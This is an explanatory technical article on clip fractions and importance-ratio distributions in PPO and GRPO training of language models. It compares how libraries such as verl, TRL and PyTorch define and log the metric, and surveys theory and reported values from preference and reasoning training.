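# Clip fractions and importance-ratio distributions in PPO training of language models

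## How the importance ratio and the clip fraction are defined and logged

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Developers use it, or similar methods, to train language models on scores for whole responses. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in well-rated responses more likely and tokens in badly rated ones less likely.

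How responses are scored depends on the purpose of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes preference fine-tuning, where a reward model trained on human judgements scores the responses, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

Generating responses is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. The responses come from the model as it was before those steps, so they become a worse guide as the model changes. PPO therefore computes the importance ratio, which is each token's current probability divided by its earlier one, and its objective stops rewarding further movement once the two probabilities differ by more than a set proportion, often 20%. The clip fraction is the share of tokens that have reached this limit, and engineers monitor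 it to gauge how fast the model is changing. The name is used for two different quantities, and software libraries differ in which one they log.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The current model samples one or more responses to each prompt, and the training program stores the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). A reward model or an answer checker then scores the responses, and the program uses the scores to compute an advantage for every token, an estimate of how much better than expected that token or its response turned out.

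At each gradient step, the program runs the model over the stored responses again, computes the probability the model now gives each stored token, and updates the weights. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on the subject, the old log-probabilities, rewards and tokens stay fixed after sampling, while the program recomputes the current log-probabilities at every step. After the last step, the program discards the batch, and the updated model samples a new one.

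A trainer can take several steps on one batch by splitting it into minibatches and updating after each, by going through the whole batch repeatedly, or by doing both. In the mathematics experiments of *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts and split them into four disjoint minibatches of 64 prompts, using each response for one update. Lambert lists two to six passes over the batch as typical for PPO on language models, and warns that beyond about six the model has drifted too far from the model that generated the responses.

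### The ratio, the advantage and the clipped objective

For a sampled token, the importance ratio is

r = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the old policy)

where both models see the same prompt and the same preceding tokens. The old policy is the model whose probabilities form the denominator, normally the one that wrote the response. A ratio of 1.5 means the token has become half as likely again since then. The log-ratio, the natural logarithm of r, is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and this difference is what the software actually computes before it exponentiates.

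The objective includes the ratio r because the tokens were sampled from the old policy. If the current model gives a token twice the probability that the old policy did, the token appears half as often in the old samples as it would in samples from the current model, so each occurrence should count double. Weighting each token by r makes this correction, at least for a single token with its preceding text held fixed.

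PPO in its full form estimates advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual score from an unfinished response, so each token gets an advantage of its own. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

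Here R is the response's reward, and every token in the response receives the same advantage A. In a group of eight where two responses earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

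Both methods then maximize the same expression for each token, averaged over the batch:

L = min( r·A , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function leaves r unchanged when it is within the clip range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. PyTorch's PPO loss sets ε to 0.2 by default, and Lambert says it is usually 0.1 to 0.2 for language models. Some recipes use a different ε for each bound, 0.20 for the lower and 0.28 for the upper.

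### Which tokens lose their gradient

Because the PPO objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token whose ratio is outside the clip range can still contribute a gradient. Zhang and colleagues give the short derivation in an appendix.

For a token with positive advantage A, the objective is A times the smaller of r and clip(r). When r is at most 1 + ε, the smaller value is r, so the objective is r·A and a gradient flows. This holds even when r is below 1 − ε, because clip(r) is then 1 − ε, which is larger than r. When r exceeds 1 + ε, the smaller value is the constant 1 + ε, so the gradient is zero.

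When the advantage A is negative, the minimum of the two products is the one with the larger of r and clip(r). The objective is therefore r·A whenever r is at least 1 − ε, even if r is far above 1 + ε, and is constant only when r is below 1 − ε.

Where the objective is r·A, its gradient is A times the gradient of r. The denominator of r is a fixed number, so the gradient of r equals r times the gradient of the log-probability. Putting the pieces together gives

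gradient = m · A · r · ∇ log π

The last factor, which statisticians call the score, points in the direction in weight space that raises the token's log-probability fastest. The mask m is 0 in the two constant cases and 1 otherwise.

| Advantage | Ratio | What has happened to the token | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above 1 + ε | rose, as intended | zero |
| positive | below 1 − ε | fell, against the intention | flows, with weight r |
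| negative | below 1 − ε | fell, as intended | zero |
| negative | above 1 + ε | rose, against the intention | flows, with weight r |

Hugging Face's *GMPO* documentation, which describes a GRPO variant, calls the standard PPO trust region, the limit on how far one round of updates may move the policy, "one-sided per the advantage sign". Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved far in the wanted direction, but keeps the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way, so that later steps can bring it back.

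A token's probability often moves in the wrong direction, because all tokens share one set of weights and a step that raises one token's probability can lower another's. The probability of a token with zero gradient also keeps changing, because of updates caused by other tokens and the momentum that optimizers such as Adam carry over from earlier steps.

### Two quantities under one name

The out-of-range share is the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clip range, whatever their advantage. The masked share is the share of tokens with m = 0, whose gradient the clip sets to zero. Under the plain PPO objective, every masked token is also out of range, so the masked share cannot exceed the out-of-range share.

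This example uses six tokens with invented numbers and ε = 0.2. Tokens 1 to 3 come from a response with advantage +1, and tokens 4 to 6 come from one with advantage −1.

| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Advantage | Out of range | Masked | Weight on the score (m·A·r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +1 | no | no | +1.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | +1 | yes | yes | 0 |
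| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 | +1 | yes | no | +0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −1 | no | no | −0.98 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 1.30 | −1 | yes | no | −1.30 |

Four of the six tokens (67%) are out of range, and two (33%) are masked. Token 6 has the largest weight in the batch even though it is well outside the range.

The gap between the two shares in a real run depends on how often token probabilities move in the direction their advantages favor. The shares would be equal if every out-of-range token had moved that way, and the masked share would be about half the out-of-range share if direction and advantage were unrelated. Tokens with zero advantage widen the gap, since they can drift out of range but have no gradient for the clip to remove. Such tokens are not rare in GRPO. In one run on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic,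 Zhang and colleagues filtered out responses to which the model already assigned very high probability. The filter removed 24.7% of training tokens, and 48.9% of the removed tokens had zero advantage, so at least 12% of all training tokens had zero advantage.

A factor-of-two difference between the two definitions of the clip fraction matters when people judge a run by rules of thumb. Lambert's debugging checklist treats a clip fraction of 0% as a sign that clipping never acts and anything above 50% as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. A run that shows 50% by one definition may show 25% by the other.

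### What the libraries log

verl, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, logs the masked share as `pg_clipfrac`. Its code computes two losses per token, one with the raw ratio and one with the clipped ratio, and counts the tokens for which the clipped loss is strictly greater. Since a loss is the negative of the objective, this happens exactly when A is positive and r exceeds 1 + ε, or A is negative and r is below 1 − ε. For a token with zero advantage the two losses are equal and the count skips it.

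verl also applies dual clipping, which caps the loss for tokens with negative advantage once the ratio passes 3. Beyond that point the loss is constant, so these tokens lose their gradient too, whereas standard PPO would keep it. verl counts them in `pg_clipfrac_lower` and not in `pg_clipfrac`, so the full share of tokens without a gradient is the sum of the two.

"Lower" there refers to a lower bound on the objective, not to low ratios. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a page about training models that generate by successive denoising steps instead of text tokens, defines `pg_clipfrac_lower` as the probability that r is below 1 − ε. The same name therefore means "ratio above 3, negative advantage" in one codebase and "ratio below 0.8" (at ε = 0.2) in a closely related one.

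The *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, lists `clip_ratio/low_mean` for ratios below the range, `clip_ratio/high_mean` for ratios above it, and `clip_ratio/region_mean` for both together. These definitions depend only on the ratio, not on the advantage, so taken literally they describe the share of ratios outside the range. But the loss code counts a low ratio only where the advantage is negative and a high ratio only where the advantage is positive, so the logged values are the masked share, split by side.

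The clip fraction is worth logging separately for the lower and upper clip bounds. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports as its main result that clipping at the lower bound makes the model's output more random, while clipping at the upper bound makes it less random. A single total doesn't show which kind of clipping is occurring.

A PPO loss in PyTorch compares the clipped and unclipped losses, as verl does, and returns the masked share, although its comment describes the number as "the fraction of ratios that were clipped", which sounds like the out-of-range share. DI-engine, a general reinforcement learning library, logs the out-of-range share. It counts every ratio greater than 1 + ε or less than 1 − ε, regardless of the advantage. RLinf's *Training Metrics* page defines `clip_fraction` as the "fraction of updates where the probability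 ratio was clipped", which could mean either count.

According to Hugging Face's own text, a higher `region_mean` in TRL means more clipped tokens. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practical guide to monitoring post-training runs, instead explains it as the fraction of tokens within the trust region, so a logged 0.02 would mean that 98% of tokens had left the range. Two metrics with similar names are not clip fractions: TRL's `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of responses cut off at the length limit, and RLinf's `clipped_ratio` is the mean importance ratio after clipping.

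The safest way to interpret a clip fraction reported in a paper or log is to find the line of code that computed it. If the code can't be found, one may only be able to say that the out-of-range share is an upper bound on the masked share under plain PPO.

### Averages over steps, responses and padding

Even with the definition settled, the figure depends on what the program averages over.

Before the first update on a batch, the current model and the old policy have identical weights, so with exact arithmetic every ratio is 1 and the clip fraction is zero. If the clip fractions over four steps are 0%, 1%, 2% and 3%, the mean is 1.5% and the last value is 3%, and a reader who sees one unlabeled number can't tell which it is. The initial zero lowers the mean most when there are few updates. With two steps, it is one of the two values averaged.

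The logged ratios also leave out the effect of the last step in each round. A program computes the clip fraction from the probabilities it needs for a step, before that step changes the weights, and the next round begins with new samples and a new denominator.

TRL defaults to one update per batch of responses, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the unclipped one. The ratio is 1 when the program evaluates it, so the clip fraction is zero however large the following step is. The same is true if the program splits the batch to fit it into memory, as long as it adds up the gradients and updates once. Zhang and colleagues saw some runs collapse with one update per batch. A bug can also keep the clip fraction at zero. Lambert's list of silent failures includes using stale log-probabilities as the current ones, which keeps the ratio near 1.

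When responses differ in length, the clip fraction also depends on whether it is computed over all tokens together or per response and then averaged. If one response has 100 tokens with 10 masked and another has 900 tokens with 9 masked, pooling all tokens gives 19 out of 1,000, or 1.9%, while averaging the two responses' shares, 10% and 1%, gives 5.5%. verl pools tokens for its clip fraction. Swift, another training library, describes its `clip_ratio/region_mean` as the average proportion of clipped tokens across responses, which suggests the second method.

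The loss can also be averaged over tokens or over responses, and this choice can differ from the one made for the clip fraction. PyTorch offers a token mean, which gives long responses more weight, and a mean over responses, which weights them equally. verl has similar options for the loss, but under the standard PPO objective it always computes `pg_clipfrac` over the pooled tokens. When the loss is averaged over responses, the 10 masked tokens in the short response above account for far more of the missing gradient than their share of the pooled 1.9% suggests.

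Padding can lower the reported clip fraction. Programs pad short responses with filler so that all rows in a batch have equal length, and normally use a mask to exclude the filler from averages. PyTorch's PPO loss with the misleading comment takes a plain mean over all positions if the caller supplies no mask. In the example, the short response would gain 800 filler positions. If their ratios are 1, they count as unclipped, and the clip fraction drops from 1.9% to about 1.1% (19 out of 1,800).

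Some algorithms compute the ratio over a unit other than the token. GSPO, a GRPO variant, uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so the clip fraction in TRL's metrics is a share of responses. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives GSPO's settings as ε = 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. The range is this small because averaging the log-ratio over thousands of tokens cancels most of the movement. A clip fraction from such a run can't be compared directly with one that counts tokens at ε = 0.2.

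### Where the denominator comes from

All of this takes the old probability as given. In practice there are two places to get it.

Sampling and training usually run on different software. Sampling engines such as vLLM are designed for throughput, while training engines are designed for numerical precision, and Hugging Face notes that the two can produce different outputs even though they are mathematically identical. The sampling engine already computes the probability of each token it draws, so it can log that probability without extra computation. Alternatively, the training engine can run the model over the finished responses once, before the first update, and record the probabilities it computes.

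The choice decides what the ratio measures. With a logged denominator the log-ratio has two parts:

log r = policy lag + numerical mismatch

When the denominator of the importance ratio is the probability recorded by the sampling engine, the ratio reflects both policy lag and numerical mismatch. Policy lag is the change in a token's probability caused by weight updates since the token was sampled. Numerical mismatch is the difference between the probabilities that the sampling and training engines give the same token at the same weights. This mismatch can move the ratio away from 1 and trigger clipping at the first step, before any weights have been updated.

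Recomputing the denominator with the training engine removes the mismatch from r, since the same engine then supplies both numerator and denominator. The ratio starts at 1 again if the engine gives the same result twice, but it may not if dropout is active, because dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. PyTorch recommends running the model in evaluation mode, which disables dropout, and treats unusual values of the effective sample size as a sign of a problem. The effective sample size is the share of a batch that still counts after weighting by the ratios, calculated as one over the mean squared ratio. It is 88% for the six invented tokens, although two thirds of them are out of range, because it depends on the size of the deviations and not only on how many tokens are out of range.

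Recomputing requires an extra pass through the model. Zhang and colleagues put this at about 4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for 128 responses of 32,000 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters, and at roughly 15% of the compute per step in their own much smaller runs. They say recomputation is nonetheless the standard recipe in verl because of the mismatch.

Recomputation does not remove the mismatch, because the tokens still came from the sampling engine's distribution. Some libraries correct for this with a second ratio, the training engine's probability divided by the sampling engine's. By default, TRL truncates this ratio to a set interval and multiplies the loss by it; another mode sets the weight to zero outside the interval. verl multiplies the losses by such weights only after computing `pg_clipfrac`, so a token can lose most or all of its gradient through the second ratio without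 being counted in the clip fraction.

Some systems sample and train at the same time, so a response may come from weights several updates old. If the program recomputes the ratio's denominator with the newest weights just before training on that response, the ratio starts at 1 and doesn't include the policy change between sampling and recomputation. The old policy in the formula is then no longer the model that wrote the response. A low clip fraction in this case shows that the policy has moved little since the recomputation, however old the samples are.

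## What theory predicts about which tokens are clipped

Updating a model's weights or switching software engines changes its logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into token probabilities. The same change in a token's logit can produce a ratio of 1.60 if the token was rare and 1.04 if it was likely. This follows from the softmax function, so it holds for any language model and any reward. If we also assume how far logits usually move, we can estimate how many tokens leave the clip range, and which ones.

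### From a log-odds shift to a ratio

The odds of a token with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The log-odds shift d is the change in the log-odds of a sampled token between the old policy and the current model. Under softmax, a token's odds equal the exponential of its own logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. It follows that

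d = (change in the token's own logit) − log Σ w_j · exp(change in the logit of token j)

The sum is over all tokens except the sampled one, and w_j is token j's share of those tokens' total probability under the old policy. If their logits don't change, d is the change in the sampled token's logit.

Let q be the old probability. A shift of d multiplies the odds by e^d, so the current probability is

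p = q·e^d / (1 − q + q·e^d)

and dividing by q gives the importance ratio:

r = e^d / (1 − q + q·e^d)

*Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this relation in the form r = p + (1 − p)·e^d, which uses the current probability p instead of the old probability q. The proof was written for numerical mismatch, but the algebra does not depend on why the logits differ. The version with q is more convenient here because the training program already has q before it takes a step.

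When q is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio is close to e^d. When q is close to 1, the denominator is close to e^d and the ratio hardly moves. Setting r equal to a limit R and solving for d gives the shift at which a token reaches that limit:

d = log[ R(1 − q) / (1 − Rq) ]

| Old probability q | Ratio at d = +0.5 | Ratio at d = −0.5 | Shift that takes the ratio to 1.2 | Shift that takes the ratio to 0.8 |
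|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.62 | +0.19 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.76 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 0.89 | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.94 | none | −1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.97 | none | −1.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | none | −3.26 |

At ε = 0.2, raising or lowering a token's logit by 0.5 moves the importance ratio outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the tokens with initial probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, but not for any of the others.

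### Likely tokens cannot cross the upper limit

The "none" entries arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in its argument against fixed clip ranges. If the upper limit is 1.2, a token whose old probability q is above about 0.83 stays below the limit even if training makes it certain. The cutoff is about 0.78 for the upper limit of 1.28 that some recipes use.

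In a correct response, the clip never stops the optimizer from raising the probability of a token that the old policy already gave 0.83 or more. The lower limit can apply to any token, since any probability can fall by a fifth, but a likely token needs a large shift to reach it. For example, a token at 0.99 has to fall below 0.792.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two changes in token probability in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.808 and stays within the clip range, although 0.19 of probability has moved to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, which is outside the range, although it gained less than 0.01. In log-odds the two changes are of similar size, −3.2 and +4.6. Li and colleagues give a milder example, in which a token at 0.08 reaches the upper limit after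 gaining 0.016, although it could in principle gain 0.92.

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) already argued that a constant clip range is stricter on actions that are unlikely under the old policy, and proposed ranges that vary with the action. Language models have very large vocabularies and sample thousands of tokens in sequence, so a batch contains many unlikely tokens even if most sampled tokens are likely.

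### How the variance of the ratio depends on probability

The identity is exact, but it gives no clip fraction until one knows how large the shifts are. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the paper that introduced a GRPO variant called ACPO, supplies a model of them. Its central lemma states that after one small update step the variance of the ratio for tokens of probability π is

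Var(r) ≈ κ²(1 − π)²

where κ measures how far the step moved the logits. The standard deviation of the ratio is therefore κ(1 − π).

The derivation starts by approximating the change in a probability as linear in the changes of the logits. The ratio then deviates from 1 by (1 − π) times the change in the token's own logit, minus the sum of the other tokens' logit changes, each weighted by that token's probability. (This is at the usual sampling temperature of 1; at temperature T the whole expression shrinks by a factor of T.) To get a variance out of this, the paper treats the logit changes as random, with mean zero, the same variance for every token in the vocabulary, and no correlation between them. The variance of the ratio is then

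σ_y² · (1 − π)² · (1 + S)

Here σ_y² is the variance of a single logit change, and S describes how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. S is close to 0 if they share it evenly and equals 1 if one token has all of it. The paper replaces S with its average and includes that average in κ². This approximation changes the variance by at most a factor of two.

For a small log-odds shift d, the identity reduces to r − 1 ≈ (1 − q)·d. The lemma follows if d has the same standard deviation κ for every token, which means that log-odds shifts must be about as large for likely tokens as for rare ones.

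The comparison of engines gives some support for this. On the open language model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, Yu and colleagues grouped tokens by probability and measured the typical size of d in each group, using the median absolute deviation. It ranged only from 0.157 to 0.288 across groups, while the same measure for the log-ratio varied by a factor of roughly 320,000. But those shifts come from numerical mismatch, and policy lag need not behave the same way. For policy lag, the evidence is a regression in the ACPO paper, which gave an exponent of 1.90 on (1 − π), compared with 2 in the lemma.

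The variance grows rapidly as π decreases, as the paper says, but it levels off below about 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.05κ at π = 0.95, 0.5κ at 0.5 and 0.95κ at 0.05, and it rises only another 5% as π falls to one in a million. Under the lemma, a token with probability 0.0001 is therefore barely more likely to be clipped than one with probability 0.01. A ratio of 100, as in the example from Qi and colleagues, requires an extraordinary shift at any probability.

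### The share of tokens outside the clip range

The share of tokens beyond a clipping limit depends on the shape of the ratio's distribution as well as its variance. The ACPO paper assumes that the ratio is log-normal, so the log-ratio follows a normal distribution, with variance τ² = log(1 + κ²(1 − π)²) and mean −τ²/2. This mean makes the average ratio exactly 1.

In any one context, the average ratio over tokens drawn from the old policy is 1 because the current probabilities sum to 1. The model also assumes an average of 1 at each level of probability separately. If training concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, the average ratio for rare tokens will be below 1, and the model will slightly overestimate it.

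Dividing the distance to each limit by τ gives two standardized endpoints:

L = (log(1 − ε) + τ²/2) / τ

U = (log(1 + ε) + τ²/2) / τ

The probability that a token lies outside the clip range is then

P(out) = Φ(L) + 1 − Φ(U)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is an out-of-range share.

In an invented batch with ε = 0.2, 80% of tokens have an old probability of 0.95, 15% have 0.5 and 5% have 0.05. For the tokens with an old probability of 0.05, at κ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.095 and τ is about 0.0948. The endpoints are L ≈ −2.31 and U ≈ 1.97, so 1.05% of these tokens have ratios below 0.8 and 2.44% have ratios above 1.2. The same steps for the other groups give the rest of the table.

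| Old probability | Share of batch | Out of range at κ = 0.1 | Out of range at κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.01% | 17.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 3.5% | 46.9% |
| Whole batch | 100% | 0.18% | 5.0% |

Tripling κ multiplies the out-of-range share by 28, because the limits lie in the tails of the distribution when κ is small. A modest change in the learning rate or the number of steps can therefore change the logged clip fraction a great deal. At κ = 0.1 nearly all out-of-range tokens are rare tokens, but at κ = 0.3 slightly more than half come from the middle group, which is three times as large as the rare group.

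The effective sample size barely falls, from 99.9% at κ = 0.1 to 99.2% at κ = 0.3, because most ratios outside the clip range are only slightly outside it.

The regression in the ACPO paper implies a κ of about 0.07, lower than either value in the table. At that value, about 0.02% of the tokens in the same batch would be out of range.

### How much the result depends on the choices made

The log-normal shape matters little at these values of κ. The ACPO paper also considers a normally distributed ratio, which gives 0.18% and 5.2% for the invented batch. Drawing d from a normal distribution with standard deviation κ and using the exact identity instead of the linear approximation gives 0.18% and 5.0%.

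The mix of tokens matters more. Yu and colleagues counted 12.2 million tokens that Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B sampled on mathematics problems before they applied any reinforcement learning. About 23% had a probability below 0.5, 19% lay between 0.5 and 0.9, and 58% were above 0.9. This model is much less confident than the invented one. Assigning the three groups probabilities of 0.25, 0.7 and 0.98, a guess at typical values within each, gives an out-of-range share of 0.19% at κ = 0.1 and 8.9% at κ = 0.3. The shares for the two batches are almost the same when the policy has moved little, and differ by nearly a factor of two when it has moved further.

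The masked share also depends on the advantages. If they were unrelated to the direction of movement, it would be about 2.5% for the invented batch at κ = 0.3. To obtain a closed formula, the ACPO paper instead assumes that the advantage is proportional to the token's centered log-ratio, log r + τ²/2, so that every token with positive advantage has risen and every token with negative advantage has fallen. Every out-of-range token is then masked at these values of κ.

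That cannot be literally true in GRPO, where all tokens of a response share one advantage while some of them rise and others fall. The paper uses the assumption only as a tractable guide, and obtains from it an expected gradient signal for each level of probability:

(1 − π) · μ(π) · H(τ)

μ(π) measures the strength of the link between advantage and movement. H(τ) is close to τ² when τ is small, then peaks and declines as more tokens leave the clip range. Rare tokens have the largest τ, so they contribute the most per token while the policy is near its starting point, but they are also the first to pass the peak as the policy moves away. Using ε = 0.2, a constant μ and token probabilities from a Qwen2.5-7B rollout, the paper found by numerical integration that likely tokens contribute more per token than rare ones once the ratios are spread widely enough. Rare tokens would plausibly lose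 influence through clipping even if the link were imperfect, but the predicted point at which this happens depends on a perfect link.

### Where the model may fail

When updates are large, the linear approximation fails first for high-probability tokens. For a token with probability 0.95 and κ = 1, the lemma gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and the log-normal model puts about 0.012% of such tokens out of range, almost all of them above 1.2. But their ratios cannot exceed about 1.05, because the new probability cannot exceed 1. The exact identity, with a normally distributed d, puts 3.7% of them below 0.8, about 300 times the log-normal figure. If more than a few high-probability tokens in a batch are out of range, the lemma's approximation does not hold for that batch.

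The assumption that logit changes are uncorrelated is wrong for the part of the change that a token's own gradient causes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the GRPO gradient at a single position. When the advantage is positive, the gradient pushes the sampled token's logit up in proportion to 1 − π and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to its own probability. If the logits were free parameters, the log-odds shift would shrink with 1 − π, the ratio would deviate from 1 in proportion to (1 − π)², and the ratio's variance would scale with (1 − π)⁴. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) uses an update rule that treats each logit as an independent parameter and moves only the sampled token's logit, which leads to the same fourth power.

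The measured exponent of 1.90 is far below 4. This suggests that most of the movement in a token's probability comes from updates for other tokens, through shared weights, and that the ACPO paper's random-shift picture is the better description. If a token's own gradient mattered more in some run, for instance with a very small batch, clipping would be concentrated even more heavily in rare tokens than the table shows.

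Correlation between the ratios at different positions does not change the expected clip fraction, but it makes the logged value noisier from batch to batch and strongly affects the ratio of a whole response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the token ratios from the start of the response up to each position. Assuming independent log-ratios with variance σ², it finds that their sum after t tokens has variance tσ², so it widens the clip range with the square root of t. If each pair of log-ratios had a correlation of 0.01, the variance over 1,000 tokens would be 11 times as large as under independence.

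The tails of the distribution may also be heavier than log-normal. In the engine comparison by Yu and colleagues, the log-odds shift had a standard deviation of 0.295 and exceeded 1 in absolute value for 1.13% of tokens, compared with about 0.07% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Policy lag under stale sampling also has heavy tails.

Heavier tails can raise or lower the clip fraction. Suppose the log-ratios in the invented batch follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, with the same variance as before. At κ = 0.1 the out-of-range share rises from 0.18% to 0.31%, and in the middle group it rises from 0.01% to 0.4%. At κ = 0.3 the out-of-range share falls from 5.0% to 4.0%, because more of the variance comes from a few extreme tokens and the other tokens' ratios stay closer to 1. Heavy tails also make κ hard to estimate,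 because a few tokens can account for most of the measured variance and make the typical token's ratio appear to have moved further than it did.

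## Clip fractions reported from preference and reasoning training

For the invented batch, the model above predicts that 0.02% of tokens fall outside the clip range at the κ implied by the ACPO regression, and 5% at a κ about four times as large. Published clip fractions range from under 5% in preference training to more than 15% in reasoning training. The highest figures come from methods that compute a single ratio for each response, so thousands of tokens keep or lose their gradient together.

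### Preference training

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with simpler algorithms in *Back to Basics*, using two preference tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both tasks and Llama-7B on the second. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average, throughout training and in all three model-task pairings. They took two gradient steps on each batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

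The 5% figure is only an upper bound, and the runs may have stayed far below it. Ahmadian and colleagues give neither ε nor an exact definition. If they counted how often the clip changes the loss, their figure is the masked share. A masked share just under 5% would go with an out-of-range share just under 10% if tokens moved up or down regardless of their advantages. Every ratio is 1 at the first of the two steps, so if the average includes that step, the share at the second could also be close to 10%. In the token mix that Yu and colleagues counted, with the same guesses at typical probabilities as before, an out-of-range share of 5% at ε = 0.2 corresponds to a κ of about 0.22, roughly three times the value from the ACPO regression.

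Responses in this kind of training can be very short. The Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues trained with PPO wrote 16.5 tokens on average in the dialogue task, so the first token made up about 6% of a response of average length. Before reinforcement learning, the model was least certain about that first token. At each later position, it put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16.

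Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the policy changes slowly from one batch to the next, and found that PPO did no worse without the clip. They contrast language model training with the benchmarks PPO was developed for, where the policy starts from random weights and a single update can be large enough to destabilize training. A language model starts from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens.

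Their settings were gentle, but other preference recipes change the policy more in each round. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI result on the same summarization task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments used ε = 0.2, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 512 responses, with four passes over each batch without splitting it.

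The Huang recipe takes three optimizer steps at learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ before the last ratio that the program can log, while the Ahmadian recipe takes one step at 10⁻⁶. An optimizer such as Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so the weights could move up to nine times as far in the Huang recipe before that last measurement. In the invented batch, tripling κ multiplied the out-of-range share by 28. The 5% ceiling therefore describes one set of hyperparameters and can't be assumed for preference training in general.

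### Reasoning training with a limit on each token

In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on about 25,000 mathematics problems. They logged the masked share (the proportion of tokens that clipping excludes from the policy update), which they call the token clipping ratio. They computed it for each microbatch, the slice of a batch that the hardware processes at once, and averaged the results, so microbatches of short and long responses count equally.

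Qi and colleagues also take the sign of the advantage into account when counting, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Not every paper separates the share of tokens that are masked from the share whose ratios fall outside the clip range. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* describes a token as contributing to the update only while its ratio lies within the clip range, which would make the two shares equal.

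Yang and colleagues found that under GRPO, the masked share rose during training for the two smaller models and gradually fell for the two larger ones. It rose for all four under DAPO, a GRPO variant that has a higher upper limit and discards every group in which all responses earned the same reward. Under both methods, the share also fluctuated widely and occasionally spiked, which an average over the run would hide.

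Yang and colleagues attribute the low overall clip fraction to the model's growing confidence. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after roughly 60 training steps, and about 97% after 100. These tokens can't reach a ratio of 1.2 because their probability can't exceed 1. If 95% of the tokens in correct responses are above 0.9, the clip can therefore mask at most 5% of them, a limit that doesn't apply to wrong responses.

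The trend also depends on how many responses have zero advantage, because the clip never masks their tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the share of responses with nonzero advantage started above 90%, fell below 50%, and averaged 43.8% over 400 GRPO steps across the four models. If that share halved while the ratios kept the same spread, the share of masked tokens would also halve.

DAPO discards the groups that cause this dilution, which may partly explain why its masked share rose on the 7B and 14B models while GRPO's fell. This can't be the whole reason, because the share of responses with nonzero advantage also fell in the smaller models, where GRPO's masked share rose.

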